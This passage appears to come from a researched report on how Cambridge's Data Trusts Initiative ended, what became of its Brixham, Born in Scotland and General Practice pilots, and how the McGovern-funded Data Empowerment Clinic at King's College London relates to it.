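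A trust would still have to persuade a very large number of GP practices to cooperate, because each practice controls its own patients' records. The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, probably lacks the staff to oversee a body of that size. NHS England could oversee it, but it has absorbed NHS Digital, the organisation whose plan had driven patients away.

The Initiative funded seven research projects and three pilots. The March 2022 announcement named only two of the pilots, Brixham and Born in Scotland. The third, the General Practice Data Trust, seems to have joined later, and its team had not held one of the research grants. By January 2023 Devaney was listing it with the other two.

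## How the Initiative ended and what followed

The Initiative probably stopped funding work around the end of 2022. It does not appear to have published a closing statement, a final report or an evaluation, so this date is based on scattered evidence, some of it much stronger than the rest.

### Dating the end

The University of Cambridge department's last news item about the programme, dated 15 March 2022, covers the first two pilots. The Initiative continued after that because the pilots were only just starting. In July, Involve, a charity that promotes public participation, led a workshop for the Initiative on how the pilot trusts could involve people in their decisions. Tim Davies of Connected by Data, which campaigns for communities to have more say over data, took part and wrote about the subject for the Initiative's blog in September. The last known post, by the Brixham team, appeared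 on 27 October 2022.

The pilots had to spend their grants or return them by 31 December 2022, and no later call for projects is known. This suggests that the programme itself ended, not only its blog posts.

The Initiative's budget also suggests that it ended at about this time. The launch notices did not give the size of the donation, but the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation's grants database, *Our Grants*, lists a 2020 grant of $795,000 (roughly £600,000 at the time) to the University of Cambridge for "establishing a Center of Excellence for Data Trust Projects". The name is different, but the recipient, subject and year match, so this is almost certainly the founding donation. If the three pilots each received the advertised £100,000 to £150,000, they cost between £300,000 and £450,000, and the seven research grants cost up to £105,000 more. The rest had to cover workshops, a project manager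 and other expenses for over two years. Unless the foundation gave more money later, there can't have been much left by 2023.

The later evidence is weaker. An undated note on the project manager's University of Cambridge profile lists them as no longer active in the department, but this doesn't show that the Initiative had ended, because people also leave programmes that continue.

The founders were still presenting the Initiative in March 2023. *AI needs to serve people, science, and society*, a talk Lawrence and Montgomery gave to a conference on public sector innovation, included a chatbot transcript from 14 March 2023, so they cannot have finished the slides earlier. They listed what the Initiative had achieved "in its first 18 months of operation", a phrase Lawrence had already used in May 2022. The Initiative was 29 months old by the time of the talk. They evidently still counted it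 among their programmes but had no newer results to add.

In November 2023, the University of Edinburgh's *Born in Scotland* (2023) still described the birth cohort study as "working in partnership" with the Initiative. The partnership may have continued in some form, but the rest of the text describes what the pilot "will" do, so it could easily have been written when the pilot began.

Cambridge's own pages don't show when the Initiative ended. On the website of Lawrence's research group, ML@CL, the Initiative still "funds research and pilot projects". The University of Cambridge's *The Data Trusts Initiative* says that the Initiative "will fund" research, although it awarded its research grants in 2021. Nobody seems to have updated these pages, so they are not evidence that the work continues.

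### The pilots after 2022

Two pilot teams published work after the spending deadline. The General Practice team's proposal for a charitable trust appeared in 2024, and Born in Scotland's animation and infographic came out in July 2023, according to the University of Warwick. The university's *Born in Scotland Data Trust* lists the Initiative as the only funder, so perhaps Cambridge gave the Scottish team more time, or the team had paid for the animation in advance.

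By February 2025 the project had a different funder. In the information sheet for its focus group, Born in Scotland named the Open Collective Foundation, a US charity that held and paid out money on behalf of other groups, so the original donor may have been somebody else. According to fundsforNGOs, the charity and the McGovern Foundation were two of the three backers of the Data Empowerment Fund, a grant programme that closed to applications in March 2024. But none of the fund's eight announced grants went to the Scottish project or to either of the Initiative's other pilots, and there is no firm evidence that McGovern money paid for the focus group.

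The project's aim had also become more modest. The 2023 description said the Born in Scotland Data Trust would "develop an infrastructure" for looking after the study's data. The 2025 sheet did not promise participants a trust of their own, and said only that their views might help to develop a model for future health research.

The study's short-term funding made a trust harder to plan. The University of Edinburgh's *Born in Scotland in the 2020's* gives the dates of the study's Medical Research Council grant as 10 January 2021 to 31 March 2025, so the grant was due to end about six weeks after the date on the information sheet. The university still lists the study as open, but neither the pilot nor the study had the long-term income that a trustee would need.

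In Brixham, the team set up a company in July 2022. Company filings summarised in Endole's *Prospect Brixham Cic* show that it filed dormant accounts for the period up to 31 December 2023, which in British company law means it had no significant transactions. The pilot's grant must therefore have gone through another organisation, possibly the architects' own firm, and the company cannot have been running a data trust with staff or a budget during the pilot.

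Natasha Nicholson, one of the pilot's leaders, became a director in August 2023, and the company became active in 2024. It finished that year with about £20,800 in the bank and liabilities of the same amount. A small non-profit can have matching cash and liabilities when it has received a grant and not yet spent it, but the summary does not include the reason for the liabilities. Endole listed the company as active in early 2026, with no reported employees.

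In 2026 Prospect Brixham is a partner in a new University of Plymouth project, *Stories of Us*, which helps people in Plymouth and Hastings use data about their neighbourhoods to influence local decisions. Residents will combine published statistics with their own accounts of living there, then present the result to councils and national government. The Arts and Humanities Research Council, a public funder, is paying for the project, and academics from Cambridge are also involved.

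This is close to what Prospect Brixham was doing in 2022, when it invited residents to look for stories in local data, but it is much further from a data trust. The University of Plymouth describes the statistics as publicly available, so residents do not have to pool any rights to use them, and its account of the project does not mention trustees. The Brixham team has kept the idea that a community should interpret data about itself but, at least in this project, has dropped the legal structure of a trust.

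### From data trusts to data stewards

Lawrence and Montgomery moved on to ai@cam, Cambridge's AI mission, which they had already discussed straight after the Initiative in their March 2023 talk. Data governance became one of their many interests, while Delacroix made it the focus of a new organisation.

Delacroix left Birmingham for a new chair in digital law at King's College London, which came with the directorship of the Centre for Data Futures. The centre studies how people can help shape systems that depend on data, from data collection to interface design. King's College London announced in *Centre for Data Futures secures prestigious Patrick J. McGovern Foundation grant funding* (2024) that the centre had won a grant, which it received in December 2024. The foundation records the sum as $400,000, about half of what it had given Cambridge. The grant also had to cover separate research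 on how the language models behind chatbots could express kinds of uncertainty that can't be reduced to a percentage.

The rest of the grant was for a Data Empowerment Clinic, which opened on 23 October 2025. Student teams from law, technology and the digital humanities work with outside organisations that want communities to have more control over data. Mohamed (2025) described the first three partners in *Launching the Data Empowerment Clinic*. One group of students would work with school leaders on involving families in decisions about data, especially families of children who are disadvantaged or have special educational needs. Another would help an Indigenous health data cooperative compare legal structures and choose one. A third would find out whether members of the "loopers", an international network of people with diabetes, wanted to share data collectively.

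The Clinic also worked with the Mozilla Foundation on *Skilling for Data Empowerment*, a set of learning materials for students and practitioners. By June 2026 the Clinic had taken on 16 students and three supervisors, according to King's College London's *Student lens*. This account describes what the students gained but gives no results for the partners, so it is too early to tell whether any of the three communities now has more control over its data.

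### Is the Clinic a successor?

Delacroix leads the centre that runs the Clinic, which the McGovern Foundation funds. Both the Clinic and the Initiative set out to give people control of data about themselves. The foundation's president, Vilas Dhar, welcomed the Initiative in 2020. He also spoke at the Clinic's opening, according to King's College London's *New Data Empowerment Clinic launches to tackle 'missing profession'* (2025).

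The Clinic trains its students for a job that also comes from the earlier work. In *"Data steward" is just one of the missing 21st-century professions*, Delacroix called for independent professionals who would represent a group of people, negotiate over the use of their data and check afterwards that companies kept to the agreement. The trustee described in the 2019 paper had much the same tasks.

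But the Clinic is a separate organisation from the Initiative. It belongs to another university, and King's does not list Lawrence or Montgomery among its staff. It teaches students and advises its partners, whereas the Initiative funded outside teams. Its grant came almost two years after the deadline for the pilots to spend their money.

It is also much less tied to trust law. The announcement of the 2024 grant never uses the phrase "data trust". It uses "data empowerment structures", a term that also covers cooperatives and other forms. The other speaker at the opening was Nigel Shadbolt, co-founder and chair of the ODI, which had argued against the founders' narrower definition. By 2025 the founders and the ODI no longer seemed much divided over which legal form should be called a data trust.

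The Data Empowerment Fund is closer to the Initiative in its method. It held an open call, received more than 800 applications from around the world and gave grants to outside groups. Jack Hardinges, who had disputed the Cambridge definition on behalf of the ODI, led the fund. Its eight projects included a database to help content moderators in Kenya document their working conditions, and software for Indigenous communities to record and share information while keeping control of it. None of the projects, as the fund described them, was a trust with independent trustees.

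The McGovern Foundation continued to fund both kinds of work the Initiative had done, building expertise and making grants, but through separate organisations and without insisting on data trusts. The Clinic is best understood as the successor to Delacroix's part of the Initiative.

### Why earlier efforts struggled

Mohamed, the Clinic's innovation director, acknowledged that many data trusts, cooperatives and similar projects had "struggled to stay sustainable". Mohamed attributed much of this to a shortage of people who understand the law, the technology and the community. Communities often lacked legal and technical frameworks, and many projects consulted people only after making the key decisions.

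The Initiative's own history gives this some support. GPAI's 2021 survey had found that the trustee's role was hard to put into practice, and a volunteer in a small town is unlikely to know both data protection law and database security. Still, the staff of a training programme have an obvious reason to see a lack of training as the main problem, and the three pilots do not fit the explanation very well. None is known to have tried to appoint a trustee and failed to find one. They had trouble at earlier stages, with short grants, the unsettled law on delegating GDPR rights and, in Scotland, finding out whether participants liked the idea. More trained stewards would have helped with some of this, but they would not have provided the money for a trustee in 2023 or changed the law.

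Delacroix's broader case for the new profession was that doctors and lawyers must put their patients' and clients' interests first, but people whose data a company wants to use have nobody in that position. Data protection officers work for the organisations that hold the data. Delacroix pointed to care.data, an abandoned NHS plan to collect GP records centrally, and to the backlash against data sharing by UK Biobank, a large health research database that had consulted its participants. These cases are good evidence that consultation may not be enough to win people's trust, but weaker evidence that professional stewards would have won it, since nobody tried them.

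The comparison with doctors and lawyers also depends on regulators, who can stop members of either profession from practising. Delacroix accepted that data stewards would need similar standards and oversight, which do not yet exist. The founders originally proposed that the courts would provide this oversight. A steward trained at King's would owe a community a trustee's loyalty only if a trust deed, a contract or some future regulator required it.
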